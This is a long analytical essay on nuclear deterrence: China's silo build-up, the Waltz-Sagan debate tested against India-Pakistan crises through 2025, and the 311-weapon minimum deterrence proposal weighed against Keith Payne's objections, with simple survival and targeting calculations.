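The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 of the silos in the desert fields. Korda (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that analysts at the Federation of American Scientists have not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to confirm this. The locations of the silos are now public, but it is still hard to tell which ones contain missiles.

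China test-fired what was probably a JL-2 submarine-launched missile on 6 July 2026. It flew more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*. A missile with that range, fired from waters near China, could reach Alaska and Hawaii but not the rest of the United States. The Pentagon estimates that China has already replaced its deployed JL-2s with the longer-range JL-3.

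The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To grow from 620 to 1,000 by the start of that year, China would have to add about 95 a year, nearly five times the increase SIPRI estimates for 2025. The Pentagon says production has slowed, and since 2022 it has not repeated its forecast of 1,500 warheads by 2035. Korda thinks further growth will probably require more plutonium, which two new reactors could supply. Zhang thinks the supply of bomb material limits growth less than people often assume.

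### Three explanations of the build-up

Zhang argues that China is building a new force because it can no longer rely on the old one to survive an American attack. He says China has always sized its arsenal against its main adversary, which in the 1980s was the Soviet Union. Once China could strike back at Soviet cities, it stopped building weapons and producing material for them. China could hardly have struck back at American cities, but in those years it regarded Washington as a quasi-ally. Its leaders began to treat the United States as their main threat after 2011, and they settled the scale of the new force during Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015 and 2016.

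The results below use the survival formula to show what the new silo fields could add, assuming each missile in them has the same 3 per cent chance of surviving that Glaser and Fetter's more favourable estimate implied for the older silos.

| Missiles in silos | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.6 | 54% |
| 100 | 3 | 5% |
| 320 | 9.6 | 0.006% |

Each missile's real chance of surviving could be higher, because an attacker who didn't know which silos were loaded would have to spread its warheads over all 320. A hundred missiles would probably meet Bundy's standard of one city if nothing intercepted the survivors. But American interceptors might stop three survivors, and would have more trouble with nine or ten. Concern about missile defence could therefore justify filling many more silos.

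An earlier prediction also supports this explanation. Before the new silos appeared, Cunningham and Fravel (2015) warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* that American advances might push China to enlarge its force or change its strategy. Glaser and Fetter describe how Washington fed Chinese distrust by refusing to say whether it accepted that the two countries were vulnerable to each other. In its white paper of November 2025, China's government similarly blames American missile defence and war-fighting capabilities for threatening strategic stability, and says that China is making its forces more survivable.

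Vulnerability alone does not explain the timing, however. By Wu's calculations, China could not count on retaliating against the United States in 2000 or 2010, yet it did not start building the silo fields until about 2020. The change of adversary that Zhang describes helps explain the delay, because a weakness that had seemed tolerable became alarming once China saw the United States as a rival rather than a quasi-ally.

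A political motive could also explain the timing. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, Zhao (2024) reports that Chinese officials want China and the United States to stabilise their political relationship before dealing with nuclear issues. If Chinese leaders believe that a larger arsenal will make Washington treat China with more respect, they don't need a precise military reason for the number of warheads. An earlier generation of leaders would have had reason to believe this after 1969, when Soviet threats forced a weak China to negotiate.

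China's behaviour fits this only in part. In September 2024 it launched an intercontinental missile into the Pacific for the first time since 1980, and a year later it paraded new nuclear missiles through Beijing. Yet in its white paper China does not acknowledge the build-up, and insists that it keeps its forces "at the minimum level required for national security". If it wanted political credit for its 620 warheads, it might be expected to mention them, though it may prefer to let foreign analysts count them while it denies being in an arms race. This makes it hard either to rule out political motives or to show that they determined the size of the force.

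Zhao's *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (2026) finds that widening gaps in perception shape the nuclear relationship more than deliberate strategy does. Wu's *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations* (2013) described one such gap, in which Chinese scholars mostly saw a more survivable Chinese force as good for stability, while Western scholars worried that a crisis would escalate.

Others think China has changed its doctrine. Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, argues that China's new sensors and command system are better evidence of this than its number of warheads. The Pentagon says Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and get a warning to a command centre within three or four minutes. Ground radars can then probably confirm the attack in time for China to launch before the incoming warheads land. In December 2024 China fired several intercontinental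 missiles in quick succession, which the Pentagon took as a sign that China could launch silo missiles rapidly.

Launching on warning would be a sensible way to protect missiles in visible silos, so it does not show that China has given up on retaliation. But Chinese leaders would lose the time that a hidden force gives them to rule out a false alarm. Launching on warning would also strain China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, since Chinese missiles would launch before any enemy warhead exploded. Cunningham and Fravel classed launch on warning as a first-use posture.

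Low-yield warheads would be stronger evidence of a new doctrine. The Pentagon says that China is probably seeking weapons of less than 10 kilotons for strikes on military targets and for controlling escalation, and that it could deliver them accurately with the DF-26 or from a bomber. China doesn't need such weapons to threaten American cities, but they would suit limited deterrence, a strategy that requires the ability to fight at every level of a nuclear war. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston suggested in the mid-1990s that China was moving in that direction. Wu wrote in 2013 that events had proved Johnston wrong, but Wu's verdict now looks premature. The new evidence comes mainly from American intelligence, however, and Korda says only that China probably has the ability to make small warheads.

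The desire to survive an American attack best explains the silos, and the change of adversary explains why China built them when it did. Neither explains low-yield warheads, if China is building them. Where China keeps its warheads is a clearer sign of how far its practice has changed. Only about 34 are deployed, so most of the missiles that the Pentagon believes are in the silos cannot have warheads on them. China could not launch those missiles within minutes of a warning, however good its satellites are. If it begins to keep warheads on them in peacetime, it will have given up the separation of warheads from missiles that Wu took as proof that its leaders put political control first.

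## India, Pakistan and the Waltz-Sagan debate

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and both said they wanted only a minimum deterrent. They have fought four wars and both claim Kashmir, so they are a hard test of whether small forces keep the peace. Kenneth Waltz had argued since 1981 that even bitter neighbours would be careful once they had the bomb. Scott Sagan of Stanford University replied that the armed forces in charge of the weapons make mistakes their governments never intended. Waltz and Sagan, both political scientists, set out their dispute in a joint book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*.

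### Why Waltz expected caution

Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, assumed that rulers want "a country that they can continue to rule". His argument required them only to be unwilling to run catastrophic risks, not to be wise or good. He cited two leaders whom Westerners considered irrational. Idi Amin of Uganda stopped goading Britain once it seemed likely to send troops, and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya kept his 1977 clashes with Egypt from getting out of hand.

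Waltz next argued that a few weapons could destroy what such rulers value. More than a quarter of Egypt's people lived in four cities, and more than a quarter of Syria's in three. He called American estimates of what deterrence requires "absurdly high", and asked whether Libya would attack Israel's nuclear weapons if two surviving bombs might fall on Tripoli and Benghazi. This puts his threshold close to McGeorge Bundy's, which was one city. He also thought it was a mistake to look for an exact threshold, because leaders are deterred by not knowing how much damage they will suffer.

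He then argued that small forces are easy to hide. Before attacking, an enemy would have to know how many warheads there were, where each one was, and that none would move or fire first. Waltz suggested that a small state might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let others suspect it had more. If the attacker can hit only ten of the twenty sites and picks them at random, its chance of hitting all ten real weapons is 1 in 184,756. If it can hit all twenty, the dummies don't help, but if each real weapon has a 5 per cent chance of surviving, there is still a 40 per cent chance that at least one does.

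Waltz concluded from these premises that new nuclear states would be cautious and would have no reason to enter a nuclear arms race, since "more is not better if less is enough". He also expected them to spend less on conventional forces, and named Pakistan as a country for which nuclear weapons could be an alternative to a ruinous conventional arms race with India.

Waltz also answered Albert Wohlstetter, who had imagined Soviet leaders striking first because they expected waiting to be worse. Waltz asked how a nuclear attack on a country that could retaliate would save a failing regime. But he accepted that leaders might strike if they believed an enemy was about to attack. Neighbours with little warning time have more reason to believe this.

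### Generals and preventive war

In *More Will Be Worse*, his half of the book, Sagan objected that Waltz had confused what rational states should do with what real ones will do. Large organisations follow routines, learn mainly from failures, and contain groups with interests of their own. Sagan therefore doubted that new nuclear states would meet three conditions for stable deterrence: the first to get the bomb must not attack its rival before the rival catches up, both must build forces that can survive an attack, and neither must use a weapon by accident or without authority.

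Sagan expected military officers to favour preventive war because they tend to think war is inevitable, prefer to attack, and leave the aftermath to politicians. His best evidence comes from the United States. In 1953 General Nathan Twining, the Air Force chief of staff, urged the Joint Chiefs to consider general war before the Soviet Union could destroy the United States. President Eisenhower asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left starvation from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

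Waltz thought soldiers might be more cautious than civilians, because they dislike uncertainty and nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would look like. He also thought preventive attacks made little sense, because an early attack only delays a weapons programme unless the attacker is prepared to repeat it or occupy the country, and a late one risks nuclear retaliation. Sagan's American evidence shows that some officers did want preventive attacks, but Truman and Eisenhower both refused.

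The clearest South Asian example of such ideas comes from India, where civilians firmly control the armed forces, although Pakistan seemed the likelier place for them to prevail because the army has ruled it for much of its history. In the winter of 1986–87 the Indian army held an exercise called Brasstacks in Rajasthan, near the Pakistani border, with about 250,000 troops and 1,500 tanks. Pakistan feared an invasion and moved its own forces.

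Many scholars had treated the Brasstacks crisis as a misunderstanding. Sagan (2001), in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, argued that General Krishnaswami Sundarji, India's army chief, had meant to provoke Pakistan to get an excuse to destroy its nuclear programme. One of Sundarji's associates said the same. General P. N. Hoon, who commanded India's western army, wrote in his memoirs that Brasstacks was a plan for war and that Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi did not know about the plan.

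In January 1987 Gandhi himself considered attacking first, including strikes on Pakistan's nuclear facilities. Sundarji said India's cities could be protected from a counterattack but could not explain how. A defence ministry adviser argued that there was too much to lose, and his view prevailed. If the memoirs are reliable, Sundarji's behaviour fits Sagan's theory and the civilians' behaviour fits Waltz's. India avoided war because the civilians had the final say, the safeguard Sagan thinks many new nuclear states will lack.

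### Can a small state hide its weapons?

Waltz thought that no state would want a vulnerable force, and that any state that could build warheads could hide them. Sagan replied that armed forces often give away their hiding places by following their usual routines. American analysts found Soviet missile silos partly because the access roads had unusually wide curves for long missiles. Pakistani road crews later built similar roads and roundabouts outside special garages at the Sargodha missile base.

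Submarines have had the same problem. In the early 1970s the US Navy tapped an undersea cable that carried Soviet submarine orders and used what it learned to follow each Soviet missile submarine in the Pacific. The Soviet navy had marked the cable with a sign telling fishermen not to anchor there. Moscow trusted the cable until a spy revealed the operation.

Sagan also expected armed forces to buy more weapons before paying to protect the ones they had. In the early 1950s, before Arleigh Burke committed the navy to Polaris, senior American admirals feared that missiles would take money from their traditional programmes.

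These examples show that hiding weapons is harder than Waltz assumed, but they do not show that India could be confident of destroying every Pakistani weapon. Finding a missile garage does not reveal where the warheads are, because Pakistan stores them separately, according to SIPRI. Separate storage makes it harder to disarm Pakistan by attacking missile bases alone. But if Pakistan uses only a few storage sites, an attacker who found them could disable many missiles without hitting the missiles themselves.

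### Accidents at close range

Sagan bases his third objection on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are too complex to predict and too fast to stop. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, a technician loaded a training tape into a working radar system, and its operators reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida.

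Safety measures can add to the danger. The United States once kept a B-52 armed with thermonuclear bombs circling over its warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, to check whether a loss of contact with the radar meant a Soviet attack. In January 1968, a B-52 on this mission crashed near the base. The crash did not set off a nuclear explosion, but if it had, the explosion would have looked like a Soviet attack.

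Waltz answered that every nuclear state had managed to control its early, crude weapons, and that new nuclear states would have every incentive to do the same. But India and Pakistan have less time to correct a mistake than Washington and Moscow had. Just before Pakistan's 1998 tests, intelligence officers told Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif that Indian and Israeli aircraft were about to bomb the test site. They may have misidentified an aircraft or invented the threat to make him go ahead with the tests. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan did not retaliate, but the launch was the kind of error Sagan had predicted.

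Short distances also make it harder to protect a force from attack and from misuse at the same time. If an enemy could kill a country's leaders within minutes, those leaders have a reason to let officers fire without further orders. That makes retaliation more certain but also increases the risk of a mistaken launch. Sagan therefore wanted both countries to store warheads separately from missiles, even though this slows retaliation.

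### What each country calls a minimum

India calls its policy credible minimum deterrence. It published a draft doctrine in August 1999 and adopted a revised version in January 2003. India promises not to use nuclear weapons first and to keep a force that can survive an attack and retaliate. The 2003 version made an exception to the no-first-use promise, allowing nuclear retaliation for a biological or chemical attack. The Week's *India expands nuclear arsenal to 190 warheads, deploys some for first time* (2026) reports that India still holds to this policy.

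India's promise not to strike first makes the survival of its nuclear forces more important, because it must plan to absorb the first strike. The policy does not fix a number of warheads, and "credible" leaves room to add more when an opponent improves its forces. India also has two nuclear opponents, China and Pakistan. According to Deccan Chronicle's *India Expands Nuclear Stockpile to 190 Warheads* (2026), India is increasingly developing weapons that can reach targets across China. A force that Indian planners consider the minimum against China may look excessive to Pakistan.

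Pakistan also began with what Sharif called minimum credible deterrence, but it never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. India has stronger conventional forces, and Pakistan wants its nuclear weapons to prevent a conventional defeat as well as a nuclear attack. In late 2001 General Khalid Kidwai, who ran Pakistan's nuclear planning staff, said Pakistan might use them if India seized a large part of its territory, destroyed much of its army or air force, strangled its economy or destabilised it politically.

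Indian officers then worked on plans for quick, shallow attacks that would stay below those thresholds. Pakistan answered with full spectrum deterrence, which aims to deter attacks of every size. Its best-known weapon for this purpose is the Nasr, a missile with a range of only 70 kilometres that could strike Indian tanks on the battlefield.

The attacker's inequality explains the appeal of Nasr. India might not believe that Pakistan would bomb Delhi over a few border villages, since India could destroy Pakistani cities in return. A strike on a tank column would do much less damage, but India might think it much more likely. But Nasr launchers have to operate near the front, where Indian troops could overrun them and commanders would be under pressure to fire early.

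Waltz's 1981 paper offers some support for very small battlefield nuclear weapons. He thought that using them early might stop a war from growing, but he warned that relying on them would weaken the threat of retaliation against cities. He said less about how a frightened officer might handle them, and Sagan's objections are strongest on that point.

SIPRI's estimates for January 2026 show how differently the two countries have built their forces.

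| Warheads assigned to | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 48 | 36 |
| Land-based missiles | 104 | 126 (24 for the Nasr) |
| Submarines | 12 | 0 |
| Other stored warheads | 26 | 8 |
| Total | 190 | 170 |

Indian and Pakistani weapons probably have low yields. The 1998 tests demonstrated yields of up to 12 kilotons, although SIPRI thinks newer warheads might reach 40. If every warhead had a yield of 12 kilotons, India would have about 10 equivalent megatons and Pakistan about 9. The single British submarine on patrol carries nearly as many equivalent megatons as either country would have. Even so, both arsenals are far larger than Waltz's ten weapons and ten dummies.

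Waltz was right that neither India nor Pakistan would build thousands of warheads. His forecast that the bomb would reduce the need for spending on conventional weapons has been less accurate, since India was the world's second-largest importer of major arms from 2021 to 2025. India's rivalry with China accounts for some of that spending.

SIPRI also thinks, with considerable uncertainty, that India may occasionally send about 12 warheads to sea on one submarine. This is the first time SIPRI has listed any Indian warheads as deployed. The submarine's current missiles have a range of 700 kilometres, so from the Arabian Sea they could reach Karachi but not Islamabad. The crew has to take complete weapons on patrol, so India would lose some of the safety of storing warheads separately.

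### The crises of 1990, 1999 and 2025

In early 1990 an uprising in Indian-controlled Kashmir raised fears of another war between India and Pakistan. Neither country had declared a nuclear arsenal, but each suspected that the other could build nuclear weapons quickly. Sood (2026) notes that people often describe the signalling of 1987 and 1990 as latent or non-weaponised deterrence. Devin Hagerty, who applied first-strike uncertainty to the 1990 crisis, concluded that nuclear states do not fight wars with each other and called this an ironclad law.

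The crisis also gave Sagan some support. Benazir Bhutto, then Pakistan's prime minister, later said the army had ordered the country's first nuclear weapon assembled without consulting her. If so, the elected head of government did not control the deterrent that may have kept the peace. It is also unclear how close India came to attacking, and if it never intended to attack, Pakistan's nuclear threat did not prevent a war.

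In 1998 Hagerty described it as an ironclad law that nuclear states do not fight wars with each other, but India and Pakistan fought the Kargil war the following year. In May 1999 India discovered Pakistani soldiers in mountain posts on its side of the Line of Control, the boundary that divides Kashmir. Indian troops and aircraft attacked them for almost two months, and more than 1,000 soldiers died. The fighting ended after Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington and agreed to withdraw the soldiers.

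Waltz's supporters point to India's restraint in the 1999 Kargil conflict, when its forces did not cross the Line of Control even though they were losing men in a difficult uphill fight. *Nuclear Stability in South Asia* concludes that nuclear weapons were critical in keeping this crisis, and another in 2001–02, from becoming full-scale wars. But Waltz had warned in 1981 that deterrence does not cover disputed territory, and Kashmir is the obvious example.

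That warning protects his theory but narrows it, since hostile neighbours often fight over disputed land. He had also written that nuclear states would have little reason to fight for small gains. Pakistan's generals seem to have thought instead that a small war was safe because India would not dare to start a large one. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* disputes that the bomb made Pakistan bolder, but during the fighting army leaders insisted that it could not become a full-scale war.

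Sharif was less sure than the generals. He said he was trying to avoid nuclear war and feared a large Indian attack, and the army may not have fully briefed him before he approved the operation. *Kargil Conflict, The*, an encyclopedia entry, says that the conflict did not come close to nuclear war but that Indian troops were within days of opening another front across the Line of Control. Indian officers also believed that Pakistan had begun to ready its nuclear forces. The generals' confidence therefore looks misplaced, and Sagan can fairly cite Kargil as a case in which an army planned a clever operation without thinking through the consequences.

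In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and attacked targets there in May. The Nation (2025) describes four days of air strikes, long-range artillery fire and drone swarms, without a direct clash of ground troops, before the two sides stopped on 10 May. SIPRI called the conflict "an unusually severe military crisis".

Neither army tried to take territory, and both governments stopped quickly, as Waltz would expect. But India struck Pakistani air bases. Sagan had warned in 2001 that conventional attacks on air bases could make Pakistan fear losing its nuclear weapons and the means to command them. Pakistan evidently did not feel forced to use its nuclear weapons in 2025, though it might have if the strikes had gone on longer or hit something more important.

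Sood finds that India's responses to terrorism grew in intensity and scope across the crises of 2016, 2019 and 2025, and that Pakistan replied more forcefully in 2025 than in 2019. Sagan wrote that after Kargil, each government believed it could make the other back down by showing enough resolve. If both governments draw that lesson from every crisis, restraint in one crisis makes the next more dangerous.

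### Strong deterrent or good luck?

India and Pakistan have never used nuclear weapons against each other, but this is consistent with more than one explanation. Sood lists six crises since the 1998 tests. The table shows the probability of getting through all six without nuclear war if every crisis had carried the same risk, independent of the others.

| Risk of nuclear war in each crisis | Chance of none in six crises |
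|---|---|
| 1% | 94% |
| 5% | 74% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 25% | 18% |

Even at a 10 per cent risk each time, peace would have been slightly more likely than not. Someone who in 1998 thought risks of 1 and 10 per cent equally plausible should now give the lower one a probability of about 64 per cent. This gives Waltz some support, but not much for a claim that the chance of major war between nuclear states "approaches zero". Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. However, Sagan can explain each peaceful year as luck.

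Close study of the crises has not produced agreement either. New Paradigms Forum's *South Asian Stability & Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* reviews a book in which Sumit Ganguly argues that nuclear weapons stabilised the region and his co-author, Paul Kapur, disagrees. A reviewer for the Arms Control Association wanted "tangible proof" that deterrence had worked, which the reviewer thought would probably require internal Indian and Pakistani documents or unusually candid interviews. Such evidence might show whether Indian leaders held back in 1999 because they feared a nuclear strike or because they wanted American support.

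Statistical studies cover many countries but very few relevant wars. In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009), Robert Rauchhaus compared pairs of states and found that when both had nuclear weapons, the odds of war dropped sharply, but smaller disputes involved more risk-taking. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller disagreed in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015). They pointed out that earlier results implied such pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, and found no significant difference using other methods.

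Their result does not show that nuclear weapons have no effect, because even a large effect could go undetected in so few cases. War on the Rocks counted only two conflicts in which the forces of two nuclear states had fought each other, Kargil and the Sino-Soviet border clashes of 1969. Countries also build nuclear weapons partly because they expect trouble with a neighbour, so a pair like India and Pakistan might have fought more often than most even without nuclear weapons.

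## The 311-weapon proposal and the case for larger forces

In 2010 James Forsyth, Gary Schaub and Colonel Chance Saltzman argued that the United States could manage with 311 nuclear weapons. Forsyth and Schaub taught at U.S. Air Force colleges, and Saltzman ran the strategic plans division at Air Force headquarters. The three cited the Kargil war as evidence, arguing that India and Pakistan had kept the fighting limited because leaders become careful when even a few nuclear weapons are involved.

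The United States did not take the advice. Six years later it had about 2,000 nuclear weapons deployed, according to *Why US Nuclear Force Numbers Matter* (Payne 2016). Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official who heads the National Institute for Public Policy, thinks presidents of both parties have been right for half a century to reject minimum deterrence.

### How the number was reached

Forsyth, Saltzman and Schaub first proposed the 311-weapon force in the spring of 2010 and explained it that winter in *Minimum Deterrence and its Critics* (2010). They assumed that all states want to survive, that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious, and that extra weapons soon add little to deterrence. These assumptions favour a small force but don't establish how small it should be.

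The proposal for 311 weapons also rests on three claims: a state can deter a nuclear war without being able to win one; the United States should keep its triad of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers; and nuclear weapons influence leaders through their destructive power, whether they are aimed at cities or missile silos.

| Part of the force | Weapons | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine missiles | 192 | 24 on each of eight submarines, four of them in port at any time |
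| Minuteman III missiles | 100 | Two squadrons of 50, at separate locations |
| B-2 bombers | 19 | Kept for signalling and for controlling escalation |

The total of 311 weapons comes from the number of submarines, squadrons and bombers the writers wanted to keep, not from a list of targets. It counts each missile and bomber as one weapon.

The 311-weapon proposal assumes that a surprise attack and failures in flight would together eliminate half the US force, leaving the United States able to strike more than 150 times. That is optimistic for a surprise attack. An attacker would know where to find the four submarines in port, the bombers and the silos. Only the 96 missiles at sea would be reasonably safe. To reach 155 strikes, 59 of the 100 Minuteman missiles would also have to survive, and every surviving missile would have to work. If no silos survived and the missiles at sea were 80 per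 cent reliable, about 77 warheads would arrive.

Seventy-seven warheads is still a large force. Forsyth and colleagues put the whole 311-weapon force at about 190 equivalent megatons, after correcting an earlier figure that was ten times too high. On average, 77 of those warheads would amount to about 47 equivalent megatons, more than Glaser and Fetter thought was needed to kill a fifth of the American population. One 300-kiloton bomb over Trafalgar Square on a working day would immediately kill about 240,000 people, and one over Mumbai would kill more than a million.

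Some critics argued that a small force might support too few suppliers or be too small to run as a professional service. Forsyth and colleagues replied that the government needs much the same factories to make ten weapons as to make 1,000, and that the Navy's SEALs show how a small force can attract good people. They admitted that private firms make the missiles, bombers and submarines, so the concern about suppliers still applies to those. They also conceded that 311 "may not be the answer".

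### What leaders count as a disaster

The 311-weapon proposal cites McGeorge Bundy as evidence that so few weapons would be enough. His 1969 essay described "an enormous gulf" between what political leaders think about nuclear weapons and what planners assume when they calculate relative advantage. He said that analysts who treated tens of millions of deaths as "acceptable" damage lived in an unreal world. He added to his remark about one bomb on one city that ten bombs on ten cities would be "a disaster beyond history", and a hundred on a hundred cities unthinkable.

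Bundy had watched two presidents make such decisions, so he is a good witness about Washington, but he had less direct knowledge of Moscow or Beijing. His remark is also weak evidence about Ellsberg's case, in which a leader expects an attack anyway.

Boyd looked for firmer evidence in what the American government does. Economists infer what people want from what they buy, which they call revealed preference, and Boyd applied this method to policy on nuclear terrorism. The United States put about 1,400 radiation detectors in its ports and helped install others at nearly 500 border crossings and airports in the former Soviet Union. It invaded Iraq partly because it feared an Iraqi bomb. Boyd concluded that American leaders would not tolerate even one nuclear explosion in an American city, and that any state able to cause one might therefore deter them.

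During the 1961 Berlin crisis, President Kennedy considered a first strike when satellites showed that the Soviet Union had only eight intercontinental missiles, but he was not confident that an attack would destroy them all. If each missile had a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed, independently of the others, the chance of at least one surviving would have been 57 per cent.

The same government also bought accurate missiles, stealth bombers and satellites suited to a first strike. Boyd argues that American leaders must either fear terrorism less than they claim or own weapons they would never dare to use. But a leader who dreads losing a city has reason to buy both a radiation detector and a missile that could destroy an enemy's bomb before launch. Boyd partly concedes this, noting that striking first doesn't require much tolerance for risk when an enemy attack is already imminent. The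 method is therefore a better guide to how a president would act in peacetime than in the last hours of a crisis.

It is also a study of how others could deter the United States. To show that 311 American weapons would deter Russia, one would need similar evidence about Russian leaders.

### Payne's six objections

Payne's first objection is that nobody knows how much retaliation will deter a given leader, and that the amount changes with the opponent and the crisis. In 1961 the political scientist Glenn Snyder guessed that the Soviet threshold was closer to ten cities than to two or fifty, and admitted it was a guess. Supporters of small forces can reply that 77 arriving warheads already allow for a large error in Snyder's guess. And if the threshold is unknown, nobody can show that 2,000 weapons are enough either. Payne accepts that both sides are speculating and calls the larger force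 more prudent. That is true only if the extra weapons do not make an opponent more likely to strike first.

His more specific concern is that an unexpected technical fault could disable a whole type of weapon. Submarine missiles would make up 62 per cent of the 311, and if they failed just as an enemy attacked the silos and bomber bases, very little might be left. A mix of weapon types guards against this, and Forsyth and colleagues wanted one too, though they could have divided their force more evenly.

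Payne next says that the force must survive a first strike under all conditions, and everyone in this dispute agrees. That requirement rules out relying on a handful of weapons at known sites, but it is a much weaker objection to a force with four submarines on patrol. The United States could also add warheads to the missiles at sea without building another submarine.

The third objection is moral. A small force usually deters by threatening cities and industry, and so threatens to kill civilians on a huge scale. Payne says advocates evade this by pretending that the choice of targets makes no difference to the number of deaths. Forsyth and colleagues are open to that charge, because they say targeting does not produce the deterrent effect and never say what they would hit. Boyd offers a better reply, borrowed from Hans Kristensen, Robert Norris and Ivan Oelrich, by proposing to aim at refineries,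 power stations and transport hubs. Many of these are close to cities, so the attack would still kill large numbers of people. An attack on hundreds of silos would also spread deadly fallout over a wide area. Payne is right that plans can differ greatly in how many people they kill, but it doesn't follow that the larger force would kill fewer.

His fourth objection is that some leaders value other things more than their cities. He cites the Carter administration's policy of threatening the Soviet leaders' armed forces and their control of the country. Such targets are numerous, and many are in bunkers. The writer Ward Wilson goes further, arguing that Japan surrendered in 1945 because the Soviet Union declared war, and that the destruction of Japanese cities had little influence.

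A leader can value his army more than his cities and still be unwilling to lose the cities. He also needs power, fuel and railways to keep control of the country. If an opponent cared only about its command bunkers, aiming two warheads at each of 50 bunkers would take 100 weapons of the right kind. A planner needs thousands of weapons only if he also wants to destroy most of the opponent's army and nuclear force.

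Payne then asks what a president would do if deterrence failed. If Russia destroyed a few American bases and the president responded by destroying Russian cities, Russia would have no reason to spare American cities. In 1962 McNamara called using a small force in this way "tantamount to suicide", and five years later Harold Brown, then secretary of the Air Force, called destroying Soviet population and industry "our poorest choice". This is Payne's best argument against a plan to fire everything at once, but a force of 311 weapons does not require such a plan, since a president could fire one missile or send one bomber and wait.

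But a small force could not protect the United States by destroying most of Russia's remaining weapons. Payne denies that he wants a war-fighting policy, but he does want forces that can limit damage. Supporters of small forces answer that the ability to destroy Russia's weapons encourages Russia to fire early in a crisis, before it loses its missiles. They can also cite the Pentagon's 1964 damage-limiting studies, which found that the Soviet Union could overcome expensive protection by adding missiles.

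Finally, the United States has promised nuclear protection to more than 30 allies. Payne doubts that an opponent would believe an American threat to destroy its cities on an ally's behalf, since the opponent would retaliate against American cities. Forsyth and colleagues answer this poorly. To the charge that a small force could not protect allies, they reply "Thank goodness" and question whether alliances are useful at all, which will not reassure Poland or South Korea.

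A stronger reply is that Payne describes a problem of will, which more warheads cannot solve unless they could save American cities from retaliation. Acton and Panda (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*, expect American promises to allies to lose credibility whether or not the United States builds more weapons. Payne's remedy is limited options, including nuclear-capable aircraft based in Europe, which call for different weapons more than a larger total.

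### Targets that stay put and targets that multiply

Aiming to destroy the opponent's weapons requires the largest forces. Boyd calls the abundance of Russian military targets the "overwhelming driver" of the American arsenal's size, and contrasts these targets with a fixed set of infrastructure targets.

Suppose a planner wants only to punish, and lists 100 power stations, refineries and rail hubs. If half the force survives an attack and 80 per cent of the survivors reach their targets, the planner needs

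100 / (0.5 × 0.8) = 250 warheads

A second planner wants to strike first and destroy the opponent's missiles in their silos. This planner loses no warheads to an enemy attack, but wants two to arrive at each silo. If 80 per cent of the warheads launched arrive, that takes 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 warheads per silo.

| Opponent's silos | Warheads needed to punish | Warheads needed to destroy the silos |
|---|---|---|
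| 100 | 250 | 250 |
| 400 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 800 | 250 | 2,000 |

If both countries follow the second rule and put each warhead on its own missile in its own silo, their forces never reach a stable size. If one country has 100 silos, the other needs 250, the first then needs 625, and the second then needs more than 1,500. Putting several warheads on each missile would slow the growth in silos but make each silo a more tempting target. If both countries wanted only to punish, each could stop at 250.

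The size of the force needed for punishment depends partly on the opponent's force. If the opponent bought enough weapons to cut the share of the first planner's warheads that would survive an attack from a half to a quarter, the first planner would need 500 warheads. Missile defences would also raise the number needed. Putting warheads on hidden submarines largely prevents the opponent from reducing the surviving share by buying more weapons.

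### Have accuracy and sensors changed the answer?

The second planner's task gets easier as weapons become more accurate. Analysts measure accuracy by the circular error probable, the radius within which half of the warheads land. If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within a distance R, its chance of success is

1 − 0.5^((R / error)²)

When R equals the error, one warhead has a 50 per cent chance and a pair has 75 per cent. The chance that pairs of warheads destroy all of 20 silos is then only 0.3 per cent. Halve the error, and one warhead has a 94 per cent chance, a pair has 99.6 per cent, and the chance of destroying all 20 rises to 92 per cent. (This ignores missiles that fail to launch or lose their way.)

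In 2006 Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that such advances had brought the United States close to nuclear primacy, the ability to destroy all of an adversary's nuclear forces in a first strike. They modelled a surprise US attack on Russia and concluded that it had a good chance of destroying all Russian intercontinental missiles, heavy bombers and missile submarines. They put the chance of destroying all 20 of China's silo-based missiles well above 95 per cent. If they were right about Russia, a force far larger than 311 weapons could still be vulnerable.

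Payne called their work a gross mischaracterisation of American policy. His objection concerns American intentions, but an opponent has to worry about what the United States could do. RAND analysts concluded that, apart from basic deterrence, American forces looked best suited to a pre-emptive attack on Russian and Chinese weapons.

Boyd objects to the idea that destroying long-range missiles disarms a country. An attacker would also have to destroy shorter-range missiles, spare warheads and bomb material. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates that about 8 kilograms of plutonium is enough for a bomb, and China has more than 200 times that amount. A surviving government could build a crude weapon and smuggle it into an American port months later. Jan Lodal, a former Pentagon official, suggested using a pleasure boat.

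This is possible but far from assured, because the country would have to build the bomb after a nuclear attack, get it past an alerted enemy, and accept the risk of a second attack in return. If it had a 50 per cent chance of trying and a 20 per cent chance of delivering the bomb if it tried, the chance of successful retaliation would be 10 per cent. That might still deter a president who felt as Kennedy did in 1961, but few governments would want to rely on it.

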